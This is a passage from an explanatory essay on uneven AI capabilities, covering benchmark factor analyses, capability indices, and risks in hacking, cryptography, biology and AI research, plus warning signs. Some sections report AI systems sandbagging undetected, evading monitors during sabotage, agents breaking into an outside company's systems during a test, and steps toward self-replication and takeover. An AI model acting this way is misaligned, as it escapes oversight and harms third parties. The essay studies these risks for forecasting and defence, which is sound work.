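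That near-zero correlation suggests that the general factor depends partly on the choice of benchmarks. Standard benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, coding and knowledge, which nearly every developer tries to improve. *AwarenessBench* (2026), which tests models on a wide range of mental functions, found correlations between functions from −0.70 to 0.91, and three of the functions correlated negatively with most of the others.

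### An index with one axis, and another with four

Epoch uses the general factor to put models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have taken all the same tests, so the index has to allow for how hard each test is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When ability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and two units above it 88%. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. Epoch rescales the results so that Claude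 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

Ho and colleagues say that one number can't really capture ability, but they use one because it is simple and works fairly well. Claude models did better than that number predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's models showed the reverse.

A single number works much less well when people are scored alongside models. Most people solve nearly all the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI but score close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single ordering of difficulty can fit both groups. In 2026 researchers therefore built a version of the index that measures four abilities and includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts.

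They named the four axes after the benchmarks that define them. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best models outperformed every human group. On agentic capabilities, they were reaching the level of a skilled generalist in the summer of 2026. On fluid intelligence, which mostly means abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person but still below experts. On the fourth axis, older question-answering tests, no comparison with people was possible because nobody had run those tests on recent leading models.

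This is good evidence that AI abilities were still uneven by human standards, but the exact profile is uncertain. Scores were available for only 6% of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark. Repeated runs of the analysis produced the same four axes only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that an expert is at least as good as a generalist at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently and put the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence. The scientific axis also rewards broad recall. A single expert knows one field, so a model can outscore the expert by remembering a lot about every field, without being better at research.

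### Ability has no natural unit

Epoch AI intends a rise from 100 to 110 on its index to be, in theory, as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026) objects, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, that nothing in the data makes this true. The size of an improvement on the index depends on the S-shaped curve that the researchers chose. Other curves can fit the scores just as well and would give improvements of different sizes.

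This matters most for claims about how fast AI is improving. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Lewis points out that many new benchmarks appeared around the same time and concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which suited the new models. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from the change in tests, though he calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

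The objection matters little for the general factor, because rank correlations use only the order of the models, and Lewis himself found that the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking. The objection is a bigger problem for measures of unevenness. To say that a model is further ahead in chemistry than it is behind in reading clocks, we need a common unit, and the jaggedness index has to base its unit on how much people vary.

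Psychologists also ask whether a test measures the ability its designers had in mind, a property they call construct validity. High correlations don't guarantee it. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined a set of cybersecurity benchmarks on which a single component accounted for 95% of the variation. Two of them, CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. Yet their rankings of the same ten models agreed on which of two models was better only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The benchmarks had incompatible rules for extracting and scoring the answers.

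Both results can be true. If a few models are far weaker than the others, they will score low on every test, and this alone can produce a very large first component. The remaining models may be so close together that their order depends on the scoring rules. A general factor can therefore be reliable for telling strong models from weak ones but nearly useless for choosing between two strong ones.

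### Deep and contingent worlds

A general factor would appear in both of the worlds that Epoch describes. In the "deep" world, skills depend on a shared ability, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, there is no shared ability, but developers pay to improve many unrelated skills because customers want them all.

Weak correlations between tasks after removing the general factor don't show which of these worlds we are in. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed the general factor from the scores of 45 models and found that the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.09. The paper takes this as a sign that the tasks are independent, but the correlation would also fall to almost nothing in a deep world, because the analysis removes the one ability that linked the tasks. Related tasks kept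 an average correlation of 0.38, which is more informative because it suggests that narrower skills exist alongside whatever the models share.

Epoch regards Claudiness as weak evidence for a contingent world and considers the large sums that developers spend on specialized training data stronger evidence. If training on one task improved all the others, developers would have less reason to buy data for each industry. The early history of language models is evidence against a contingent world, because training on ordinary web text produced models that beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

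Experiments that change a model's training are more informative than tables of scores. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave all models the same practice for a benchmark before testing them on it. Without this practice, across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, two benchmarks typically agreed on which of two models was better about 76% of the time (Zhang, 2026). With it, Zhang and colleagues found much closer agreement, and a single number per model could reproduce nearly the whole table of scores.

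Unequal preparation can also make one model look much more capable than another. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. Those versions scored 27 percentage points higher on average. Wang and Heckel then showed each model one question with its answer and had it attempt the benchmark's questions repeatedly without the answers, reinforcing whichever answer it gave most often to each. After this practice the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on output from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept an advantage.

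These experiments support the idea that models share something general, but it may be the ability to learn a task with practice rather than the ability to do one without practice. A model could learn every skill easily and still need to be taught each one, as the separate-skills account holds. Larger models also tend to learn most things better, so Kearns's point about size applies here too.

The correlations are evidence against the idea that a model's abilities in different fields are unrelated. They also make it unlikely that one ability explains all the scores. They don't distinguish between retrieval, separate skills and general reasoning, because a model that had memorized more of everything would also score higher on every benchmark. They also don't show whether models fail where a general reasoner would succeed, since a weakness that all models share doesn't lower the correlation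 between their scores.

Epoch suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has prepared them for, and checking whether the results follow the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what was in the training data, and because benchmarks that the best models fail attract more attention than those they pass. The answer would matter for forecasting, because in a contingent world progress would stay broad only while developers paid for it, whereas in a deep world skills would improve even if nobody paid for them, including skills that developers would prefer the model not to have.

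## Which dangers need one strong skill and which need many

How dangerous an AI system's uneven abilities are depends on what a particular harm requires. The fourth premise of the reassuring argument is that an AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it could handle really new situations. That is plausible for some catastrophes, but at least one kind doesn't seem to require this ability.

Anthropic's safety policy separates known weapons from new ones. Anthropic applied the policy in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks that describes two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it can significantly help a team with expert backing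 make a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

To reach the lower threshold, a model must be able to combine published information and give the guidance a typical expert could. Language models should be good at this even if the retrieval account is right. The model's users would supply the intent, the laboratory and the manual work, and nobody would need an original idea. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview reaches this threshold, and put safeguards in place without waiting to be certain.

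The higher threshold does require originality. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview fell short of that threshold because it was limited in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and sorting good hypotheses from bad. So the fourth premise is more plausible for new weapons than for known ones, but under Anthropic's definition known weapons are potentially catastrophic too.

### How many skills a harm needs

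Some harms need only one very strong skill. An AI system that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software could expose banks and hospitals to attack even if it fails at simple tasks like reading a clock.

That one skill still depends on others. Morris and colleagues point out that planning a biological attack or breaking into a computer system combines reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. They also doubt that a model that is very weak at some skills could have much effect on society, however strong it is at others. Chess programs, for example, play far better than any person but aren't dangerous. People who call hacking a single skill assume the model can already follow instructions, write code and keep track of what it has tried.

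For other harms, people supply the skills that the system lacks. Transformer compares a narrow but dangerous AI to a toddler with a gun, a comparison that fits this case best because someone else has to make and load the gun. Toner expects combinations of people and AI, which she calls centaurs, to matter for quite a long time because people can make up for AI's weaknesses. She is thinking mostly of useful work, but people can do the same in a cyberattack.

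An AI acting alone would need nearly every skill at once to take over and keep control. For years, it would have to obtain money and computing power, copy itself, stay hidden, keep its hardware running and respond to opponents who adapt. One bad weakness could end the attempt, so the system's weakest skills matter more than its strongest.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has tested models on simplified versions of some of the early steps. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 tasks related to self-replication. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep their access. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real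 conditions.

At least one of the other skills has improved since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. These results show what Astra can do if it tries, because OpenAI had told it to do these things. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall.

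The list also assumes that the AI is acting alone. An AI with money could hire people to do whatever it does badly, and they wouldn't need to know who was paying them. Models did especially well at obtaining money compared with most other steps, so an AI might need fewer of the listed skills itself to take over.

### Two systems with the same average

A simple example shows how much the type of harm affects when an AI system becomes dangerous. Suppose that one system scores 90, 80, 50, 20 and 10 on five skills, and another scores 50 on all five. Both average 50, and every skill improves by 10 points a year. The table shows how long each system takes to become capable of three harms.

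| What the harm requires | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Any one skill at 80 | Now | 3 years |
| All five skills at 60 | 5 years | 1 year |
| All five at 60, but people supply the system's two weakest | 1 year | 1 year |

The uneven system can already cause the first harm, because two of its skills are at 80 or above. It won't be able to cause the second for five years, because its weakest skill has to rise from 10 to 60. If people supply the skills at 10 and 20, the weakest remaining skill is at 50 and needs only a year to reach 60. Human help therefore shortens the uneven system's delay by four years but doesn't change the even system's.

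The first row assumes that any one of the five skills is enough. Suppose instead that there are five harms, each requiring a different skill at 80. The uneven system can cause two of them now and the others after three, six and seven years, an average wait of 3.2 years. The even system can cause all five after three years. Unevenness hardly changes the average wait, but it makes the first harms possible sooner and the last ones later. People would have no time to prepare for the first two harms and six or seven years for the last two, whereas with the even system they would have three years to prepare and then face all five at once.

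Real skills don't all improve at the same rate, and a very strong skill can sometimes make up for a weak one. But the example still shows why neither the average nor the floor is enough to judge danger. Both systems have the same average. The uneven system has a floor of 10 and the other has a floor of 50, so the uneven system looks safer by that measure. It is safer for the second harm, but not for the first.

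### Narrow power and dependence on people

Morris and colleagues give an argument for each side. They call the first the "Golem Problem", after the clay figure of Jewish legend that follows orders too literally. A model might be superhuman at coding or science but lack the common sense to use that power safely. It could then pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, and malicious people could misuse it.

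A system with deep weaknesses, however, can't carry out a complicated plan by itself. It repeatedly needs people to help with the things it does badly, and those people can watch what it is doing. Morris and colleagues think such a system arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than an equally strong one without the weaknesses. They call for research on how unevenness relates to actual risks.

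These arguments can both be right because they concern different harms. The first is about accidents and misuse, for which one or two skills may be enough. The second is about an AI acting independently for a long time. In the worked example, the first argument applies to the top row and the second to the middle row.

An incident in 2026 looks a lot like the Golem Problem. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was not part of the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a later experiment that used the hardest tasks from the same test, with tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the trials, while Astra never did. So the older model had the skill to break in but did not reliably stop where it was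 supposed to.

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in response. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the company later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in. The break-in was a loss of control in a small sense, and it didn't require general intelligence. Nothing suggests that the agents could have kept what they had gained against people trying to remove them.

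Dependence on people is a safeguard only if those people notice the danger and want to stop it. An employee who reviews an agent's work may do both, but an accomplice won't want to stop it, and someone who has come to trust the agent may approve whatever it asks for.

### Hacking

In about two and a half years, models went from failing most beginner hacking tasks to completing most expert ones. AISI tests them on tasks that require breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks, and two years later they completed about half. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of the tasks that normally require more than ten years of human experience. A year later, Mythos Preview completed 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

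In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as reaching its "High" threshold for cybersecurity ability. On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and decided not to release it generally. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that only a handpicked group of technology and security companies would get it, and that OpenAI was planning a similarly restricted release. According to Anthropic's system card, the company's safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from general release.

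Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a joint effort to repair important software, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

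AISI also tested whether the model could combine the steps of an attack. It built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It failed a second simulation, of an industrial site, but ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported in May that a later version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

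Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles the public evidence and distinguishes finding a flaw from turning it into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at turning flaws into working attacks, though the estimate could be anywhere from three to thirteen months. Its advantage at finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so more searching could explain much of the rise. In curl, a code library that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

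AI abilities are uneven even within hacking, where models learned to find flaws before they learned to exploit them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the strongest models in February could barely build working attacks in simulations with most defences switched off. By April, Mythos Preview could build complete attacks against some of the world's most widely used software.

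A model reaches "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold for cyber ability, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra had. Astra had scored 100% on a public test, but its training data might have included the answers, so OpenAI wrote another test using 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate trials by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

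Attacks on defended networks are harder to judge. In AISI's simulations, nobody watched the network and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the results show only that Mythos Preview can take over small, weakly defended systems once it has access. OpenAI's trials show that Astra can break well-protected software, which is a different task from staying hidden while a security team looks for it.

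### An ability that came with programming

Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking ability comes from its skill at reasoning and at writing code as an agent. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI news item, reports that the company did not train the model on security tasks.

If so, an ability rose sharply although nobody had trained for it directly, as Epoch AI would expect in a deep world. If skills were strictly separate, we would expect a much smaller improvement. But hacking and programming require similar skills. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code and work out where it goes wrong, as a programmer does when fixing an ordinary bug. The example therefore shows that skill carries over within computing, but not that it carries over to biology, where the same model had weaknesses that kept it below Anthropic's higher threshold.

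Even this limited carry-over makes safety harder. A company can't avoid building a dangerous hacking ability by leaving hacking out of the training, unless it also stops improving the model's programming, which is much of what its customers pay for. It has to rely on safeguards and on restricting who can use the model. More generally, Morris and colleagues think a rising floor makes dangerous spikes more likely.

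A supporter of the fourth premise might reply that Mythos Preview does handle new situations, at least in software. That seems true. Nobody had found these flaws before, and Cheng and colleagues quote a specialist who had dismissed one plan of attack as too complex. The model then carried it out with no public description to copy. But this reply defends the premise in a way that undermines the argument that depends on it. If hacking at this level requires the ability to handle new situations, then language models already have that ability in one dangerous field, and their mistakes elsewhere are no reason to think the danger is far off.

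### Weaknesses in cryptography

Mathematical ability can be dangerous in the same way. Cryptography protects data with problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so anyone who finds a quick solution may be able to read private messages or forge signatures.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two such findings in July. Researchers used Mythos Preview to significantly weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also used it to find a new attack on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither finding affected systems in use.

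The attack on HAWK is easier to check than the AES result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results (2026)*, a cryptography blog post, explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed, and experts still have to check it, even if there is a formal proof.

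On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly and are not publishing their methods. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency.

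According to the joint statement, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so an attacker would not have to build or smuggle anything to create them. The main thing missing was the insight, which a model might supply if it were strong enough at mathematics, even if it were weak at other things. Using that insight could still take computing power and access to the protected data.

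The defence needs much more than mathematics. Every organization that uses the affected methods has to find them in its own systems, replace them and check that everything still works. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to finish this work in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027. Few other organizations have as much technical help, so a weakness that an AI can find with one strong skill may take years of varied work to remove.

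### Biology

Models reached expert level in biology earlier than in hacking. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions. Models passed that score at the start of 2024, and by late 2025 the best were about 60% above it. In mid-2024 a model first beat experts at working out why an experiment had gone wrong. Later that year, models started to write usable instructions for complicated laboratory procedures, and AISI had some of these tested in a real laboratory to confirm they were feasible.

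Models also helped beginners. AISI compared two groups of people without scientific training, one using leading models and the other only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan for a procedure with viruses were 4.7 times as high in the group with models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the model group would have. A successful experiment takes much more than a feasible plan, but AISI also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

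OpenAI's models were approaching the company's "High" threshold for biology by June 2025, eight months before it treated any model as "High" in cybersecurity. But Anthropic's judgement on new weapons shows that some of the hardest parts of biology were still beyond Mythos Preview in April 2026. AISI had found a similar gap on a smaller scale in 2025. Models could retrieve the pieces of DNA needed for a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, but they struggled to design a whole one and sometimes put the pieces in the wrong order.

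Much of the difference between biology and hacking probably comes from how easily models can practice each. A program can check at once whether an attack on software worked, but a biological experiment takes days or weeks and needs a person to carry it out. Models could therefore give expert advice on biology well before they could do original work in it.

### AI research

The third ability, AI research, is harder to date because it covers many tasks. The best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that would take a person at least an hour in late 2023, and more than 40% by mid-2025. Writing software is a large part of AI research, but a researcher also has to choose a good question and recognize when a result is wrong.

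Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of speed, so that two years of progress take one. The company concluded in April that Mythos Preview had not reached it, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The model's abilities had improved faster than the previous trend, and Anthropic had to judge whether AI's own contributions to research were the cause. It attributed the improvement to other factors.

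Anthropic's staff at first believed that the model was making major discoveries. When the company followed up on these claims, it found that each contribution was real but "smaller or differently shaped than initially understood", according to its account quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This judgement is eight months old, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

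The table puts the three abilities side by side.

| | Early sign of high-level skill | Developer's threshold | What lagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Beat experts on open-ended questions, early 2024 | Near OpenAI's "High" in June 2025 | Designing a whole plasmid (2025), new weapons (April 2026) |
| Hacking | First expert-level task, April 2025 | OpenAI's "High" in February 2026 and "Critical" in September 2026 | Building working attacks, until April 2026 |
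| AI research | Over 40% of hour-long software tasks, mid-2025 | Below Anthropic's in April 2026 | Independent discoveries |

Which danger came first depends on the standard used. Biology came first if the standard is expert knowledge, but hacking was the first to reach a developer's top threshold. The thresholds aren't equally demanding, and each company sets its own, so the dates give only a rough ranking.

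### Whether defences come first

Toner argues for pushing defensive uses of AI now, and her argument depends on AI abilities improving unevenly. If they all improved together, people could wait, because the defensive ones would arrive with the rest. She would also push research on making AI itself safe.

She compares the transition to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The fluid will end up at one temperature, but on the way it forms swirls that are much hotter or colder than the average. AI may eventually be better than people at nearly everything, but the order in which its abilities arrive will still determine who gets hurt in the meantime and who can respond.

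In cybersecurity, the same skill helps attackers and defenders, so the outcome depends on who gets it first and how fast they use it. Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing by sharing Mythos Preview with its launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and with more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that by early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organizations.

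AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the discovery of an ability and its practical use by malicious people. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models as good as Mythos Preview to become widely available within six to twelve months. OpenAI released Astra in September but limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Models whose weights anyone can download are a bigger problem, because users can cheaply remove their safeguards. AISI estimated that these models were four to eight months behind the best closed models in 2025. If that gap held, a downloadable model as good as Mythos Preview would appear between August and December 2026.

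Defenders also have to repair the flaws they find. *IAPS's Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from a policy research group, warns that repairs may not keep pace with discoveries. It also cites a UK government estimate that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months before. In August, AI and security companies published an open letter urging people to act during what they called the "defenders' window".

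Defenders had an earlier opportunity too. For a time, models could find flaws but seldom exploit them, which favoured defenders because they don't need to exploit a flaw to repair it. Epoch AI thinks earlier models might have found many of the flaws that Mythos Preview did. If so, it was not enough for the skills to arrive in that order, because few organizations spent much on looking for flaws until a model could also exploit them.

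Defenses seem more likely to lag behind attacks in biology than in software. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine needs trials and factories. AI might help design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test and manufacture it. Causing an outbreak also takes physical work, even with AI advice, but only a small group has to succeed at it, whereas a vaccine has to reach whole populations.

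### Could AI research fill the valleys?

All of this assumes that AI's weaknesses last. An AI that was very good at AI research might use that skill to remove them, as some people expect.

People now fix a model's weaknesses entirely on computers, from collecting examples to testing the retrained model, and models are already good at several of these steps. If an AI could do the whole cycle cheaply, it could work on hundreds of weaknesses in parallel, including ones that no company would pay people to fix. It might also find a training method that needs fewer examples, which would help with all of these weaknesses.

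Morris and colleagues add that a model doesn't need original ideas to speed up research. Much of the work is engineering, such as writing code and scheduling experiments. A model that did this very well would free researchers to think and could also get more experiments out of the same computers. They mention that exceptional skill at learning new abilities could also speed up research.

The benefit depends on how much of the work AI doesn't speed up. Suppose engineering takes 60% of the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The project then takes 46% of the original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the engineering took no time, the project would go only 2.5 times as fast, because the other 40% would be unchanged. To get beyond that, AI would have to take over choosing the questions and judging the results, which is where Mythos Preview's contributions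 fell short.

Toner's reasons for uneven AI abilities are also reasons to doubt that automated AI research could quickly remove every weakness. An automated researcher would still face results that are slow to check, procedures that nobody has written down and skills that need physical practice. Another of Toner's examples is managing a group of people with competing interests over a long period. A model might practise with simulated people, but somebody would have to check that they behaved like real ones.

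These obstacles would slow the process without necessarily stopping it, since a good enough researcher might find ways to learn from very little feedback.

Suppose that the uneven system in the worked example has AI research as its strongest skill, at 90, and that this raises the growth of the other four skills from 10 points a year to 25. All five skills then reach at least 60 in two years instead of five. If the weakest skill needs physical practice and still grows by only 10 points a year, reaching that level still takes five years. But if people supply that skill, the system's other skills all reach at least 60 in about a year and seven months.

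A spike in AI research ability is therefore unusual, because it may do little harm directly but could bring forward the harms that need every skill at once. How much warning people would get depends on whether AI's weakest skills improve along with the rest, and on whether anyone is willing to supply the skills AI still lacks.

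## How well warning signs track dangerous capabilities

Banks, hospitals and governments can prepare for a dangerous AI ability only if they have some warning. A warning sign is evidence, available early enough to act on, that a dangerous ability is near. A good one appears before nearly all dangerous abilities and rarely appears when none is near. Somebody also has to act on it, which depends on who sees it and what they have agreed to do.

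False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous models are rare. Suppose one new model in twenty has a certain dangerous ability, and a test flags 90% of the models that have it but also 10% of those that don't. Out of 200 models, 10 are dangerous, and the test flags 9 of them. It also flags 19 of the 190 safe ones, so only 9 of the 28 alarms, about a third, are real. A company that has already delayed two releases because of false alarms may ignore the third alarm.

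It helps to use two tests, a cheap one that catches almost every dangerous model and an expensive one that weeds out the false alarms. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommends something similar. Its expensive tests, called limit evals, are the hardest ones anyone could run in practice. In one, a model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. If a model fails a cheap test of something the full task requires, it should fail the full task too, so nobody needs to run the expensive test.

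Uneven abilities make easy tests less reliable. A person who fails at something easy will usually fail at something harder of the same kind, but Bhatia's small model solved nearly every scrambled 15 puzzle and failed one that needed a single move. A tester who started with the easiest puzzles would have concluded that it couldn't play at all. Failing a test that people find easier than the harmful task therefore rules out danger only if the test covers a skill the task requires.

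### What to watch under each account

Which signs give early warning depends on why models succeed. If one broad ability explains most of their success, a rise in a general index such as Epoch AI's would be a reason to expect every dangerous capability to improve, including hacking and biology, even if nobody had tested them.

If models have separate skills, investment in a skill is a better warning sign. Before a model can design proteins well, someone has to hire biologists, collect data and build practice tasks. Outsiders might see some of this in job advertisements and what data companies offer for sale, months before the model exists. But developers keep most of it private, so a government that wanted to use this sign would probably have to require them to report it.

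If models only retrieve, they could not help with a procedure unless their training data described it. People would then watch mainly for dangerous publications and leaks, and developers could reduce the risk by leaving certain documents out of the training data.

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability shows the limits of each warning sign. The model found flaws that no document described, so the supply of text would have given no warning. Anthropic reportedly did not train it on security tasks, so someone watching only for investment in hacking would have missed it. Investment in programming would have been a better clue. A general index would have suggested that abilities were improving, but not which one was about to improve sharply.

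These signs can be used before the dispute about how models work is settled, because all three take little effort to check compared with the damage they might prevent. They are also useful when they conflict. If a company spends heavily on biology data while its models' general scores stay flat, that is a good reason to test the models on biology.

### The floor and the spikes

Morris and colleagues propose tracking both the floor, the level a model reaches on every task, and the spikes above it. Companies' safety policies already look for spikes in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Morris and colleagues expect tracking the floor to give earlier warning, because specialized abilities develop more readily in a model with a higher floor. They also think a rising, smoother floor may mean that a model is becoming able to carry out complicated plans.

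This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it works. Researchers could test it by reconstructing the floors of models released since 2023 and checking whether those floors rose before hacking ability did.

The result would depend heavily on the choice of tasks. In March 2026, a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the best AI scored 0.26% on the unfamiliar video games of ARC-AGI-3. Including that benchmark would have put the floor near zero, so anyone waiting for the floor to rise would have had no warning. A floor based only on skills that hacking requires might have given better warning, but it would measure readiness for one danger rather than general ability.

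The jaggedness index is even harder to use as an alarm, because a rise could mean that a dangerous spike is growing, while a fall could mean that a model is losing the weaknesses that made it depend on people. At most, a change in the index is a reason to look at the model's full profile.

### Why steady progress can look sudden

A model that improves at a constant pace can still seem to acquire an ability suddenly. This can happen with the harmful project because all fifty of its steps must succeed. In the table, the error rate halves from each row to the next.

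| Errors per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Average successes in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| 5% | 8% | 1.5 |
| 2.5% | 28% | 5.6 |
| 1.25% | 53% | 10.7 |

Someone who tested the whole project twenty times at each stage would probably see no successes in the first two rows and then a rapid rise. They could have predicted that rise from the first few rows by counting errors per step, which halve at each stage.

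In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities that appeared in larger language models and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from smaller ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these abilities could seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model has to add two long numbers and gets credit only if every digit is right. Its score stays near zero until it gets almost every digit right, then rises sharply. If it gets credit for each correct digit, the score rises smoothly.

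Both sides were partly right about warning. A smooth measure often exists, and testers who find it get earlier notice. But some harms resemble the strict scoring, because an attacker who completes 49 of the 50 steps may achieve nothing. Testers also have to find the smooth measure before the jump. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) made this look more feasible. It reported that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which researchers could predict from weaker models.

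AISI scored models on its simulated attack on a company network by counting the steps they completed, so scores could rise gradually. Claude Opus 4.6 completed half the steps on average, and Mythos Preview later became the first model to finish. If AISI had counted only completed attacks, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Good scores on written biology tests have not shown how much a model helps a novice do laboratory work. In AISI's study, novices were much more likely to write a feasible plan for a procedure with viruses when they had a model's help. But *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from CSIS, a Washington policy research centre, reports a trial in which 153 people had to do the work in a real laboratory. AI made no significant difference to how many of them completed the stages of the work.

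The models may have helped even though the trial found "no significant difference". Very few novices may be able to finish work of this kind, and a trial of 153 people can then detect only a large effect. Suppose the participants were split evenly and four of the 76 without AI finished. About 13 of the 77 with AI would have had to finish for the difference to be statistically significant, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate.

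AISI found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. That finding may also be compatible with the trial, because some of those novices might have succeeded without the model.

Still, the trial is the better guide to the danger from novices, because a written plan leaves out most of what goes wrong in the laboratory. Written question tests are now almost useless as warnings of this danger. Models first beat experts on them in early 2024, so a warning threshold set at expert level was passed nearly three years ago.

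The same tests can understate the help that experts get. CSIS describes a study from August 2026 in which researchers used AI models trained on genomes to design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. The project needed specially trained models, skilled people and a lot of laboratory screening, so it is weak evidence of what a beginner could do. But neither a chatbot quiz nor a trial with novices would have revealed the ability.

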